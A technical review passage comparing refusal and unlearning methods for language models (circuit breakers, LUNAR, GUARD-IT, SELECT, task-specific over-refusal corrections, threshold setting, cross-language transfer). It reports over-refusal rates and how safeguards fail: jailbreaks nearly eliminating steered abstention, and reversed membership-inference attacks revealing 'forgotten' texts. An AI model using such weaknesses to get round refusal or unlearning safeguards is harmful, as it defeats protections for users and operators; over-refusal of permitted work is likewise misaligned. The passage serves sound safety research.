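Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train a model on two sets of text. One contains harmful requests and replies. The other, the retain set, contains ordinary conversations and, for models that already refuse harmful requests, examples of those refusals. During training, a frozen copy of the original model supplies the hidden states for comparison. The two loss terms are

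$$L_{\text{barred}}=\big[\cos(h_b,\,h_b^{0})\big]_+\qquad\qquad L_{\text{retain}}=\lVert h_r-h_r^{0}\rVert$$

where $h_b$ and $h_r$ are hidden states for barred and permitted text in the model being trained, $h_b^0$ and $h_r^0$ are the same states in the frozen copy, and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ again replaces negative values with 0. The retain term holds permitted representations still. The barred term falls to zero once a barred representation is perpendicular to its original direction.

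At step $t$ of $T$, the total loss is

$$\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)L_{\text{barred}}+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

so training starts with the barred term alone and ends with equal weight on both. The constant $\alpha$ sets the overall scale. Zou and colleagues applied the loss at layers 10 and 20, and 150 steps took 20 minutes on one GPU.

In Llama 3 8B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following, barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00.

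Circuit breakers have no separate detector, so an operator cannot adjust a threshold after training. The boundary between refused and allowed queries depends on the two sets of training text and on how far the effect spreads beyond them. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, the protection extended to similar categories, and it spread further from broad categories than from narrow ones such as cybercrime. This spread is useful for preventing harm in general, but a model trained to refuse questions about rivers could also fail on questions about oceans. Yunis and colleagues later used circuit breakers to restrict models to specific tasks.

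### Why the output can be nonsense

The barred term pushes a hidden state away from its original direction without specifying a new one. Suppose a barred query's original hidden state is (4, 3). Moving it to (3, −4) gives a cosine of 0 with the original, and moving it to (−4, −3) gives a cosine of −1, but both have zero loss. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a vast range of directions has zero loss, and most of them probably don't correspond to any text the model learned to produce.

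The model can therefore begin a harmful answer and then switch to meaningless text. In one test, Zou and colleagues supplied the opening of a drug recipe as the start of the model's reply. In Mistral 7B, the hidden states changed while the model was still processing that opening. When they disguised the drug's name with hyphens, the hidden states changed only after the model had begun generating text.

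Broken text also makes false positives harder to count, because it contains no refusal phrase. Zou and colleagues tested 500 ordinary requests from real users and counted a circuit-broken model's reply as a refusal if it contained a stock refusal phrase or had unusually high perplexity. The refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% in Llama and from 2.0% to 3.4% in Mistral. They checked the original models' replies only for stock phrases, so the rates before and after circuit breaking are not strictly comparable.

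A probe can stop the model without garbling its output. Zou and colleagues trained probes on the same two sets of text, checked every token of the reply, and substituted a refusal message if a probe flagged any of them. They set the threshold to give about as many false positives as the circuit breakers. Over five test conditions, the average success rate of harmful requests to Llama fell from 32.6% to 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The attackers in these tests did not know about the probes, so the real gap between probes and circuit breakers could be larger. Still, an operator who wants a polite refusal can get most of the circuit breakers' protection without retraining the model.

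### Training towards a refusal

Zou and colleagues suggested sending barred representations towards a refusal direction, but left this to future work. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, tested the idea. Their loss for barred text is

$$\lVert h_b-(h_b^{0}+c\,v)\rVert^2$$

where $v$ is a direction of length 1 and $c$ sets the size of the shift. A second term again holds permitted text still. For $v$ they used the weights of a probe that separates harmful from harmless instructions.

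The barred material was hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. After training, Llama 3 8B refused 100% of harmless instructions, up from 3.8%. When it was trained towards a random direction instead, it refused only 4.8%, so the choice of direction caused the refusals. The model's MMLU score fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%, so a check of general ability would again have missed these refusals.

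The retain set probably explains much of this failure. It consisted of Wikipedia text, which doesn't resemble user requests, so the training did little to stop the model from refusing harmless instructions. Zephyr 7B, trained on the same material, refused 37.5% of harmless instructions, up from 8.6%. Like a detector's training examples, the retain set for a ban on rivers should include questions about oceans, written the way users write them.

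### LUNAR

In February 2025, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, proposed a more specific destination. They collect reference prompts that the model already declines, either harmful requests or questions about invented things such as imaginary countries. The shift is the difference between two averages:

$$r=\mu_{\text{ref}}-\mu_{\text{forget}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is the average activation for the reference prompts and $\mu_{\text{forget}}$ the average for the data to forget. Training moves the activations for the data to forget by $r$ and keeps those for retained data where they are.

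Each layer of the model contains a small network that ends by multiplying an intermediate vector $z$ by a matrix $W$. LUNAR retrains $W$ in one chosen layer and freezes everything else.

Shen and colleagues choose the layer by using a text encoder to compare the replies that redirection produces at different layers. They measure how similar the replies are to statements such as an apology for lacking the information ($s_1$), and to reasons that don't apply, such as danger or ethics ($s_2$). They pick the layer with the largest $s_1-s_2$. For example, they would pick a layer with $s_1=0.6$ and $s_2=0.2$ over one with $s_1=0.7$ and $s_2=0.5$, although its replies are slightly less like the desired ones. Subtracting $s_2$ helps avoid the false warnings that can come with a refusal derived from harmful requests.

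Shen and colleagues also show that, with squared distances, the best $W$ has an exact solution, a form of ridge regression. Leaving out the ridge penalty, the solution changes the output of the matrix to

$$W'z=Wz+(w\cdot z)\,r$$

where $w$ is the vector that comes closest to giving $w\cdot z=1$ on the data to forget and $w\cdot z=0$ on the retained data. So $w$ is a linear probe, and LUNAR in effect builds a detector and a steering vector into a single matrix. The detector has no threshold. An activation with $w\cdot z=0.4$ moves 40% of the way, so a neighbouring query can get part of the shift. In practice the researchers train by gradient descent, which only approximates this solution.

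### What the LUNAR tests found

The main test used PISTOL, a dataset of 20 invented contracts with 20 questions about each. The researchers trained a model on all the contracts and then made it forget one. They measured the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the model's reply. The table gives this share for Llama 2 7B and shows how similar its replies about the forgotten contract were to a set of good refusals.

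| Method | Forgotten contract | Other contracts | Similarity to good refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training without the contract | 0.341 | 1.000 | 0.355 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.200 | 0.890 | 0.524 |
| LUNAR | 0.007 | 0.922 | 0.677 |

Direct preference optimisation is a standard fine-tuning method, used here to train the model to give answers such as "I don't know". When asked for the contract's effective date, the model trained without the contract gave a made-up date, while the LUNAR model replied that it could not determine the date.

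The other contracts are close neighbours, since the questions about them have the same form. LUNAR's 0.922 is therefore encouraging, although those questions were also in the training data. The tests don't include any neighbours that were absent from training, and they measure word overlap instead of counting refusals.

LUNAR also worked on single facts from the models' original training, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. The overlap between the models' responses and the forgotten answers fell to 0 in all three models tested. For retained facts, the overlap was 0.98 in Llama 2 and Qwen2 but 0.86 in Gemma.

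A single contract or fact is much narrower than a subject such as rivers, and removing a second contract with LUNAR lowered the score on the remaining ones from 0.922 to 0.848 in Llama, from 0.943 to 0.777 in Qwen2 and from 1.000 to 0.823 in Gemma. An operator who kept adding subjects might lose more of the permitted answers each time. The method also requires a model that can already decline questions, because refusals are its only source of reference activations.

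### GUARD-IT

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga et al., 2026) presented GUARD-IT, an unlearning method that changes no weights. It first groups the documents to forget into clusters, using a small sentence encoder separate from the language model. For each cluster, it then averages the language model's hidden states at one layer, about a quarter of the way through the model.

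When a query arrives, the sentence encoder turns it into a vector. The gate selects every cluster whose centroid has a cosine of at least 0.55 with that vector. If there are none, the query passes through the unchanged model. Otherwise, GUARD-IT averages the hidden-state vectors of the selected clusters to get $p$ and removes the part that points along the average for retained data, $\mu_r$:

$$v=p-\frac{p\cdot\mu_r}{\lVert\mu_r\rVert^2}\,\mu_r$$

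It then rescales $v$ to the typical length of a hidden state, giving $\hat v$, and applies

$$h'=(h-\alpha\hat v)\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert h-\alpha\hat v\rVert}$$

The fraction restores the original length, so only the direction of the hidden state changes. Suppose $h$ is (3, 4), with length 5, $\hat v$ is (5, 0) and $\alpha$ is 0.2. Subtracting (1, 0) gives (2, 4), with length 4.47. Rescaling gives about (2.24, 4.47), which has length 5 and points about 10° away from $h$. Turani and colleagues preserve the length because changing it can disrupt later layers.

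The main test of GUARD-IT used TOFU, a dataset of questions about invented authors. A higher memorisation score means that the model gives a lower probability to the answers it should forget, so more is forgotten. In Llama 3.2 1B, GUARD-IT raised this score from 0.07 to 0.68 with 40 questions to forget, and from 0.09 to 0.63 with 200. Utility, a combined score on other invented authors, real authors and world facts, stayed at 0.60.

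Utility at this size fell to 0.00 when the researchers removed the gate, merged all the clusters into one vector and applied it to every input. That test changed both the gate and the clusters, but lowering the threshold while keeping the clusters also reduced utility, which suggests that the gate matters a great deal. The 3B model's utility fell less, from 0.67 to 0.52 for the smaller set of questions.

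### A gate that doesn't read hidden states

GUARD-IT's gate worked well without using the language model's activations. In tests with Llama 3.2 1B and the 200-question set, it opened for 86% of the questions to forget and 1% of held-out questions. When Turani and colleagues wrapped the questions in jailbreak prompts, it opened for 74%. Rewording the questions did not measurably affect forgetting.

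Even a gate that only matched words worked about as well as the sentence encoder. This fits the earlier evidence that much of the signal comes from vocabulary and that a detector can sometimes use a text encoder instead of hidden states, even if the system still uses hidden states to change the answer.

However, the test favours simple gates, because questions about an invented author usually include the author's name. A word filter for questions about rivers would need a list of river names, since a question about the Nile need not contain the word "river", though a sentence encoder would probably handle it. Hidden states may be more useful for a category such as legal advice, which depends on what the user is asking for as well as on the words in the request.

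External gates also have trouble with neighbouring queries. Some questions about authors the model was meant to remember scored above the threshold because they resemble questions about the forgotten authors. Turani and colleagues set the threshold using general web text, not neighbouring queries.

### Withholding an answer and removing knowledge

A model can still store an answer that it refuses to give. Suppose a model has learned that an author's mother was a game developer. After refusal training, it might almost always start its reply with "Sorry". But if someone starts its reply with "Her mother was a", the model might still give "game developer" a probability of 90%. A model that had never seen the fact would give those words a very low probability. Unlearning aims to change what the model can produce under any prompt, not only how it usually replies.

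Turani and colleagues tried to measure the difference by keeping GUARD-IT's gate and replacing the rotation with a system message telling the model to refuse.

| Llama 3.2 1B | Memorisation score, 40 questions | Memorisation score, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Gate with refusal instruction | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Gate with rotation | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Trained without the questions | 0.62 | 0.65 |

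They conclude that a refusal instruction stops the model from giving the answer but leaves the knowledge easy to recover. The reasoning is sound, but the control tests it poorly. With the refusal instruction, the model's replies still had an overlap of 0.80 with the forgotten answers for the smaller set and 0.72 for the larger. The gate opened for 86% of the larger set, so the overlap would have been around 0.12 if the model had refused each of those questions. The small model apparently ignored the instruction most of the time, so the experiment compares rotation with a refusal that mostly failed. A reliable refusal vector might have scored differently.

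The rotation doesn't remove the knowledge either, so anyone who deletes GUARD-IT's stored vectors gets the original model back. Even while it is running, the rotation leaves detectable traces of the forgotten texts. Turani and colleagues tested five attacks that try to tell whether a text was in the training data. A model that had never seen the texts would give an AUROC of 0.5. Four of the attacks gave about 0.25, because the forgotten texts scored as less familiar than new ones. An attacker who reversed the decision rule would reach about 0.75.

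Methods that retrain the model may also leave the knowledge in place. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may only mask it. Shen and colleagues tested LUNAR by skipping the layers it had changed, and the overlap between Llama 2's replies and the forgotten answers rose only from 0.007 to 0.117. But some replies were garbled, such as an interest rate of "22222222%", so skipping layers may have damaged the model too much for the test to show whether the knowledge was still there.

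Unlearning is often the wrong goal for a ban on a subject. A model that has lost a fact may invent a replacement, as the model trained without the contract did. GUARD-IT has the same problem. When asked about a fictional author's parents, a florist and a game developer, the 3B model described a chef and a florist instead of abstaining, and the 8B model gave the correct answer despite the rotation.

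A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Shen and colleagues note that a model can use this information even if it was trained without it. A chatbot with no knowledge of rivers could still summarise an article about the Nile that a user pasted in, so the operator would still need a gate and a refusal.

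## False positives on neighbouring topics and tasks

A gate that refuses questions about rivers must still let through questions about oceans. The SELECT benchmark, published in December 2024, tests this for harmless subjects.

### A tree of harmless subjects

Vasisht and colleagues took their subjects from YAGO 4.5, a public knowledge graph that stores facts as links between things. They started from five broad headings (people, places, products, organisations and creative works) and followed the "is a" links down up to six levels. Under each of the lowest categories they sampled up to five examples, such as the Nile under rivers. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each of the 394 subjects in the resulting tree, including one about the most scenic rivers in Europe. The researchers used 20 questions per subject to set up the methods and the other 30 to test them, giving 11,820 test questions.

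A subject's neighbours in the tree are its siblings, which share a parent with it, and its ancestors, such as bodies of water for rivers. SELECT counts refusing a query about either as a false positive. This is slightly unfair for ancestors, because someone who asks what pollutes bodies of water is partly asking about rivers, and some operators would want the model to refuse.

The benchmark also has 156 compositions, which join two subjects through one of 12 templates. One example is books about people, and another is the damage that nylon production does to rivers.

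The steering method resembles CAST. For each subject, the researchers collected 20 questions about it or its subcategories and 20 about other subjects. Only five of the latter came from sibling or parent subjects. They built the detector from 15 questions of each kind and used the other five of each to choose layers and a threshold. They compared steering with two prompts and two kinds of fine-tuning. One prompt was an instruction to abstain from the subject, and the other added six examples and an instruction to reason before answering. The table gives percentages averaged over Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2.

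| Method | Abstention rate | Generalisation to subcategories | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional steering | 87 | 61 | 86 |
| Instruction only | 78 | 54 | 79 |
| Instruction with examples and reasoning | 92 | 72 | 67 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 87 | 79 | 69 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation | 63 | 46 | 85 |

The averages for prompts hide large differences between models. Gemma 2 2B refused only 25% of target questions with the bare instruction. The longer prompt raised that to 99%, but the model also refused 77% of neighbouring questions. Steering was more consistent, with a specificity between 79% and 91% in all four models.

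The researchers could not steer GPT-4o because they had no access to its activations. With the longer prompt, it scored 99.7% on abstention, 79.6% on generalisation and 94.6% on specificity, all higher than steering achieved in any open model. GPT-4o had written the questions, which may have raised its scores.

### Which method over-refuses

In the SELECT paper's results, steering refused fewer questions on neighbouring topics than supervised fine-tuning did. Its generalisation was about 26 points below its specificity because it declined too few questions about particular rivers, not too many about oceans. The paper's introduction nevertheless uses this gap, which was about 10 points for fine-tuning, to conclude that prompting and steering lead to over-refusal. Later in the paper, Vasisht and colleagues recommend steering for cases where specificity matters, which fits their results better.

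The gap is also a poor measure of quality. A model that refused half of all questions at random would have a generalisation of 50%, a specificity of 50% and no gap. The sum of the two is more informative, because random refusal gives 100 points at any refusal rate. Steering scores 147, supervised fine-tuning 149 and the longer prompt 139. Steering and fine-tuning therefore separate barred subcategories from permitted neighbours about equally well, and differ mainly in how readily they refuse. A looser threshold might bring steering close to the fine-tuning results, but Vasisht and colleagues did not vary the threshold.

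The training examples may also explain some of the difference. Half of the questions used to teach the fine-tuned models to refuse were about subcategories, compared with a quarter of those used to build the steering detector. A lack of knowledge explains less, since when the researchers asked the models whether one subject was a type of another, wrong answers accounted for only about 35% of the missed subcategories.

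High specificity means little if the model rarely abstains on target questions. In a small test, Vasisht and colleagues wrapped questions about 30 subjects in ten known jailbreaks and reported the worst result. With steering, Llama then declined 0.3% of target questions, and its specificity rose to 100%.

### Narrow subjects and combinations

In Llama, abstention rates were about 7 points higher for subjects five levels down the tree than for those at the top, but specificity was lower. Subjects further down are much closer in meaning to their neighbours. The neighbours of rivers, for example, are oceans and lakes, while those of a broad heading such as places are people and products. Lee and colleagues similarly found that allow-lists work better for subjects far from the others.

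Broad bans can instead miss questions they should cover. When Llama was prompted or steered, abstention was 20% to 60% lower for subjects five steps below the target than for subjects one step below it. A ban on places, for example, would miss many questions about the Nile. Fine-tuned models abstained about as often on distant subjects as on close ones.

Subjects that were hard to bar with one method were not generally hard to bar with another, and most correlations between methods were below 0.5. An operator therefore can't assume that a subject that was hard to bar with a prompt will also be hard to bar with steering. How often a subject appeared in a large collection of training text made little difference to how hard it was to bar.

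Banning a combination of concepts produced far more false positives than banning a single concept. For example, a ban on bodies of water in England should cover rivers in London, but not bodies of water in Africa or England in general. For such combinations, the specificity of steering fell from 86% to 64%, and that of supervised fine-tuning fell from 69% to 48%. Abstention rates stayed at 88% for steering and 83% for supervised fine-tuning.

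Suppose, for example, that one coordinate of the hidden state is 1 for bodies of water and another is 1 for England, and that the system should refuse questions about bodies of water in England. Those questions lie at (1, 1) and unrelated questions at (0, 0), so the difference between the means is (1, 1). Taking the dot product with this difference gives barred questions a score of 2 and unrelated questions a score of 0, which puts the halfway threshold at 1. A question about lakes in Africa, at (1, 0), and a question about English history, at (0, 1), both score exactly 1, so a little noise is enough for the system to refuse them. A threshold of 1.5 would separate them from the barred questions, but an operator would discover this only by testing questions that match half of the combination.

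### Refusals without stock phrases

Mistakes in counting refusals particularly affect specificity. SELECT's method of looking for stock phrases and checking length counted 8.8% of genuine answers as refusals, compared with 13.1% for phrase matching alone. The combined method also missed 3.6% of genuine refusals.

If these rates applied to neighbouring questions, the measured specificity $m$ would depend on the true specificity $s$ as follows:

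$$m = 0.912\,s + 0.036\,(1-s)$$

A measured value of 86% would then correspond to a true value of about 95%. However, under the same formula no method could measure above 91%, and the bare instruction reached 98% in Gemma 2 2B. The error rate on ordinary answers must therefore be lower than assumed, and the true specificity of steering is probably between 86% and 95%.

Phrase matching works less well on newer models. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) studied Qwen3-Next-80B, a model that reasons before it answers. When asked about politically sensitive topics in China, the model often changed the subject, left information out or gave an official narrative instead of openly refusing, so the researchers had to use a second language model to judge whether each response was a refusal. SELECT would probably also need a second model as a judge to give reliable results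 on current models.

### Why most refusals can be wrong

Suppose users ask 1,000 questions about a barred subject and 10,000 about neighbouring subjects. At the average rates for steering, the system correctly declines about 870 questions and mistakenly declines about 1,360, so only 39% of its refusals are correct. At the rates for supervised fine-tuning, it correctly declines about 870 and mistakenly declines about 3,080, so only 22% are correct.

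If half of the 1,000 barred questions concern subcategories such as the Nile, steering produces only about 740 correct refusals and the same 1,360 mistaken ones.

The result depends heavily on what users ask. With only 1,000 neighbouring questions, the model would wrongly refuse about 136, and 86% of its refusals would be correct. A travel company's chatbot might get many questions about lakes and coasts for every one about rivers, whereas most questions to a general chatbot have nothing to do with water. SELECT doesn't measure specificity on unrelated questions. Specificity should be higher on these, but even a 1% error rate on 100,000 unrelated questions would add 1,000 wrong refusals.

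A stricter threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more of the target category. The estimates below assume that the detector's scores for target questions, subcategories and neighbours are each normally distributed with the same spread. The first row gives the SELECT averages for steering, and the other rows show the effect of raising the threshold.

| Specificity | Target questions declined | Subcategory questions declined | Correct refusals in 1,000 target questions | Wrong refusals in 10,000 neighbouring questions |
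|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 87% | 61% | 870 | 1,360 |
| 95% | 72% | 39% | 720 | 500 |
| 99% | 46% | 17% | 460 | 100 |

At 99% specificity, most refusals would be correct, but the system would answer more than half of the questions it should decline. An operator who needs both kinds of error to be rare therefore needs a better detector, because changing the threshold alone would not be enough.

### Requests that stay with their own task

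In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) looked inside models for the cause of wrong refusals. They studied neighbouring tasks instead of neighbouring topics, using harmless tasks applied to alarming text, such as translating a sentence about making chlorine gas or identifying the sentiment of a question about killing someone.

The researchers put texts into twelve fixed task templates to make 3,725 prompts. Llama 3.1 8B refused 37% of the translation requests, 28% of the sentiment requests and 24% of the requests for keywords. It refused fewer than 2% of requests to label parts of speech or shuffle words. The researchers count any refusal of a harmless task as a mistake, whatever the text contains. That is debatable for translation, since a translated weapon recipe still explains how to make the weapon.

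At layer 12, the hidden states clustered by task, and the wrongly refused requests fell within their own tasks' clusters. A wrongly refused translation request, for example, lay close to translation requests that the model had answered, not among the harmful requests it had refused. Within a task, the centroids of refused and answered requests were about half as far apart as the centroids of different tasks.

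Silhouette scores show the same pattern. The score for one request is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance to its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The average was 0.45 for the task clusters, but at most 0.17 for refused and answered requests within a task. So the task separates requests much more clearly than the refusal does.

The clusters are unsurprising because every request for a given task began with the same instruction. A probe could identify the task with 80% accuracy at the first layer and 99% by layer 6. The position of the refused requests is more useful, because it suggests that small shifts within a task can lead to a refusal and that these shifts differ between tasks.

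### The limits of one correction

A common way to reduce wrong refusals is to delete the direction that separates refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones. This works well only if the same direction accounts for the wrong refusals. If the shift behind a wrong refusal has a cosine of $c$ with the deleted direction, the share of its length that remains is

$$\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

In one comparison in Llama, the cosine was 0.41, so 91% of the shift would remain after deletion. In the comparison with twelve tasks, it was 0.67, so 74% would remain. But deletion would remove the entire shift that leads the model to refuse harmful requests.

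Maskey and colleagues compared this deletion with their earlier method, which uses a different correction for each task. The table gives the percentage of requests that Llama refused.

| Correction | Harmless tasks refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 65 |
| One shared direction deleted | 25 | 20 |
| Task-specific correction | 0 | 30 |

The shared correction removed more correct refusals than wrong ones. It still more than halved the wrong refusals, so the small part of the shift it removes must have a large effect on behaviour. The task-specific correction eliminated the wrong refusals, but also more than half of the correct ones. These results come from a single run with few examples. The original five-task dataset contained only 48 wrongly refused requests.

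The geometry was also less clear in other models. In Llama, the best single direction accounted for 80% of the refusal directions for harmful requests but only 47% of those for wrong refusals. The figures were 79% and 75% in Qwen2.5 7B, and 74% and 67% in Gemma 3 4B. In Gemma, the average directions for correct and wrong refusals had a cosine of 0.90, so deleting one would leave only 44% of the other's length. A single correction might therefore reduce wrong refusals much more in Qwen and Gemma than in Llama, but it would be just as likely to remove correct refusals.

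Larger models may separate kinds of refusal more clearly. García-Ferrero and colleagues used steering to cut political refusals in Qwen3-Next-80B from 92% to 24%, and the model still refused 99% of harmful prompts. Similar steering in two related 4-billion-parameter models lowered refusals of harmful prompts from about 98% to 78% in one and from 99% to 55% in the other. The method used to compute the steering vector also matters, because simpler methods weakened safety refusals even in the 80B model.

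### Different thresholds for different tasks

The form of a request affects its hidden state, so a detector that blocks a topic such as rivers may need a different threshold for each task. Suppose the detector gives questions about rivers a score of 6 and questions about oceans a score of 4. It gives requests to translate a sentence about a river a 3, and requests to translate one about an ocean a 1. No single threshold works, because it would have to be above 4 to allow ocean questions and below 3 to catch river translations. Using a threshold of 5 for questions and 2 for translations separates the two topics correctly in both tasks.

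*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) applies a similar idea to conversations. Its system uses one reference threshold for users' requests and another for the model's replies, then adds the same offset to both. The researchers use benign conversations to choose an offset that meets a target for false alarms. An operator could use the same scheme with one reference threshold per task.

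Setting a separate threshold for each task requires examples of every task and a reliable way to recognise each one. Maskey and colleagues' probe was 99% accurate, but that probably overstates how well it would recognise tasks in practice, since real users don't follow templates and may ask for a summary and a translation at once. If the system mistakes a question about oceans for a translation request, it applies a threshold of 2 to a score of 4 and wrongly refuses. If it mistakes a request to translate text about rivers for a question, it applies the higher threshold for questions and fails to refuse.

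Using a different refusal vector for each category doesn't prevent false positives. The eleven directions that Joad and colleagues tested raised correct and wrong refusals together, and directions built from sparse autoencoder features did no better. In Llama, features linked to requests for help with crime made the model refuse 59% of harmful prompts and 98% of benign ones. Task-specific correction can do better because the task determines which requests it changes, whereas adding a refusal vector to every request pushes all of them towards refusal.

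The same limit appears in the 80B model when steering has no gate. García-Ferrero and colleagues raised the refusal rate on world politics questions from 25% to almost 50% with little effect on general prompts, and to 72% with a modest effect on them. When they aimed for 100%, the model also refused most general prompts.

### Near misses as training examples

A more direct remedy is to add near misses to the permitted examples. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in fine-tuning in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They argue that a model trained to refuse a harmful request also learns to refuse its harmless parts. For example, a request for help breaking into an office filing cabinet to steal documents contains an ordinary request about opening a filing cabinet.

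GPT-4o removed the harm from each training request and changed as little else as possible. After fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful and ordinary requests, a Llama 3 8B model without safety training refused 71% of these harmless versions, up from 4%. It refused 45% of looser rewrites that left out several details. In a similar experiment with Llama 2, the benign requests that the model refused lay closer to the harmless versions in its hidden states than the benign requests it answered did.

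Xue and colleagues then used 248 harmless versions as the permitted training examples instead of about 22,000 Alpaca instructions. The table gives the Llama 3 model's results in percent. OR-Bench contains benign prompts that resemble harmful ones, Koala contains ordinary conversations, and SORRY-Bench contains harmful requests.

| Permitted training examples | OR-Bench prompts refused | Koala prompts refused | SORRY-Bench requests answered |
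|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.8 | 5.0 | 85.7 |
| Alpaca | 99.9 | 57.2 | 1.4 |
| Near misses | 59.2 | 21.1 | 8.0 |

A small set of well-chosen examples reduced wrong refusals far more than a set about 90 times as large, but the model still refused most of the OR-Bench prompts and answered more of the harmful requests. With reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning, training on near misses cut refusals on OR-Bench from 98.5% to 57.1%, but the share of harmful requests answered rose from 8.2% to 25.3%.

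The permitted examples had to be very close to the barred requests. When rewrites could leave out one detail, the model refused 54.6% of Koala prompts instead of 21.1%, almost as many as with Alpaca. It also answered fewer harmful requests, 3.5% instead of 8.0%. Closer permitted examples therefore reduce refusals of neighbouring requests, but the model answers more of the barred ones.

An operator with few questions about rivers can still include many near misses about oceans and lakes as negative examples. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* found, in tests on detecting spam and dishonesty, that probes with one to ten positive examples generally worked better with many negatives than with an equal number of negatives. However, those tests did not focus on near misses.

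### Setting a threshold for neighbours

The best threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* chooses the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 5 for missed targets, 2 for false positives on near misses, and 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic.

Suppose one threshold misses 10% of targets and flags 20% of near misses and 0.1% of ordinary queries. Its weighted error is

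$$\frac{5(0.10)+2(0.20)+50(0.001)}{57}\approx 0.017$$

A stricter threshold misses 20% of targets but flags only 5% of near misses and 0.01% of ordinary queries. Its weighted error is 0.019, which is higher than the first threshold's, even though the first flags four times as many near misses. Preferring the first threshold makes sense for a system that looks for rare misuse, but a travel company that wants to answer questions about lakes would have to give near misses a higher weight.

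The operator also needs enough neighbouring questions to set the threshold reliably. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among $n$ of them. The true false-positive rate will exceed 5% only if all $n$ score below the level that 5% of neighbouring questions exceed, which has a probability of $0.95^n$. This probability falls below 5% at $n=59$, the minimum that *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) gives for a 5% false-alarm limit with 95% confidence. By the same calculation, a 1% limit requires 299 questions. SELECT's detectors had only five questions from outside the target category for setting the threshold, which may account for some of their mistakes.

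### What fewer wrong refusals cost

A system can also try to correct wrong refusals after it has started steering. *OPIUM* (2026) reports that, in tests on Qwen2.5 7B, an ordinary refusal vector cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 32.5% to 14.1%, but also cut the share of benign requests that the model fully answered from 56.3% to 38.4%. The paper's correction raised the benign share to 61.3%, above its original level, but it also raised the harmful share to 27.5%, which undid about three-quarters of the vector's protection. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correction raised the share of benign requests fully answered only from 39.0% to 41.0%.

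Ordinary tests can miss some of the safety lost when wrong refusals are reduced. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tested five ways of reducing wrong refusals in four models of up to 8 billion parameters. One method removes the part of the wrong-refusal direction that overlaps with the correct-refusal direction, then deletes only what remains. In Llama 8B, this raised the share of difficult benign prompts answered from 43% to 100%, while the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell only from 97% to 94%. But when a jailbreak was added before the same harmful requests, safe responses fell from 55% to 30%. Every method reduced safety under jailbreaks in every model, by 5 to 30 points, even though refusing harmful requests was one of each method's goals.

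## Whether a boundary learned in one language holds in others

An operator who builds a river detector from English questions will probably also get questions about rivers in Hindi or Swahili. The ban can fail in those languages in three separate ways: the direction that separates rivers from other subjects may no longer separate them, the refusal vector may no longer produce a refusal, or the threshold may no longer fall between river questions and other questions.

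Most evidence on transfer between languages concerns harmful requests, and some concerns questions a model cannot answer. No one appears to have trained a region for an everyday subject on English queries, used it to trigger refusals, and tested it in other languages. Vasisht and colleagues left multilingual tests of SELECT to future work.

### How a change of language moves a cluster

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. English river questions centre on (4, 0) and other English questions on (0, 0), so the direction between the means runs along the first coordinate, and the threshold halfway between them is 2. Suppose also that asking the same questions in Swahili adds (−3, 5) to every hidden state. The Swahili river questions then centre on (1, 5) and the other Swahili questions on (−3, 5).

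The direction separates the two Swahili groups as well as before, because they are still 4 apart along it, and the AUROC would be the same in both languages. But both groups now lie below 2, so the system answers the Swahili river questions. With an offset of (3, 5), the other questions would move to (3, 5) and the system would decline nearly everything in Swahili. The second coordinate doesn't affect this flat boundary, but it would matter if the boundary were a sphere of radius 2 around the English river centroid. The Swahili river questions would then fall outside the sphere even if the offset were only (0, 5).

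Centring each language removes a constant offset:

$$h' = h-\mu_\ell$$

where $\mu_\ell$ is the average hidden state of queries in language $\ell$. With equal numbers of river questions and others, the English mean is (2, 0) and the Swahili mean is (−1, 5). In both languages the river questions then centre on (2, 0) and the others on (−2, 0), so a threshold of 0 works for both. The averages have to come from a similar mix of subjects, though. If only one Swahili question in ten is about rivers, the Swahili mean is (−2.6, 5). The other questions then centre on −0.4 along the first coordinate, close enough to the threshold for many of them to cross it.

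*How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that probes identified the language of a text with over 90% accuracy at every layer after the initial embedding, in six models and five languages. This shows that activations differ by language, but not that the offset between languages is constant or that it points along the direction for any particular subject. Even a small shift, though, could make a detector with narrow margins misclassify queries. In IBM's demonstration of conditional activation steering, the everyday requests scored at most 0.004 above the threshold. If another language lowered all scores by 0.005, the gate would open for all of them.

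### What is known about subjects

Detectors for ordinary subjects have been tested in English. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, trained a detector on permitted texts alone. It learns which sparse autoencoder features tend to follow one another from layer to layer in Gemma 2 and flags texts whose features follow an unusual sequence. In an early version of the method, using features from adjacent layers instead of single layers raised the average AUROC from 0.84 to 0.92. The datasets, which include news articles and requests to assistants, are all in English.

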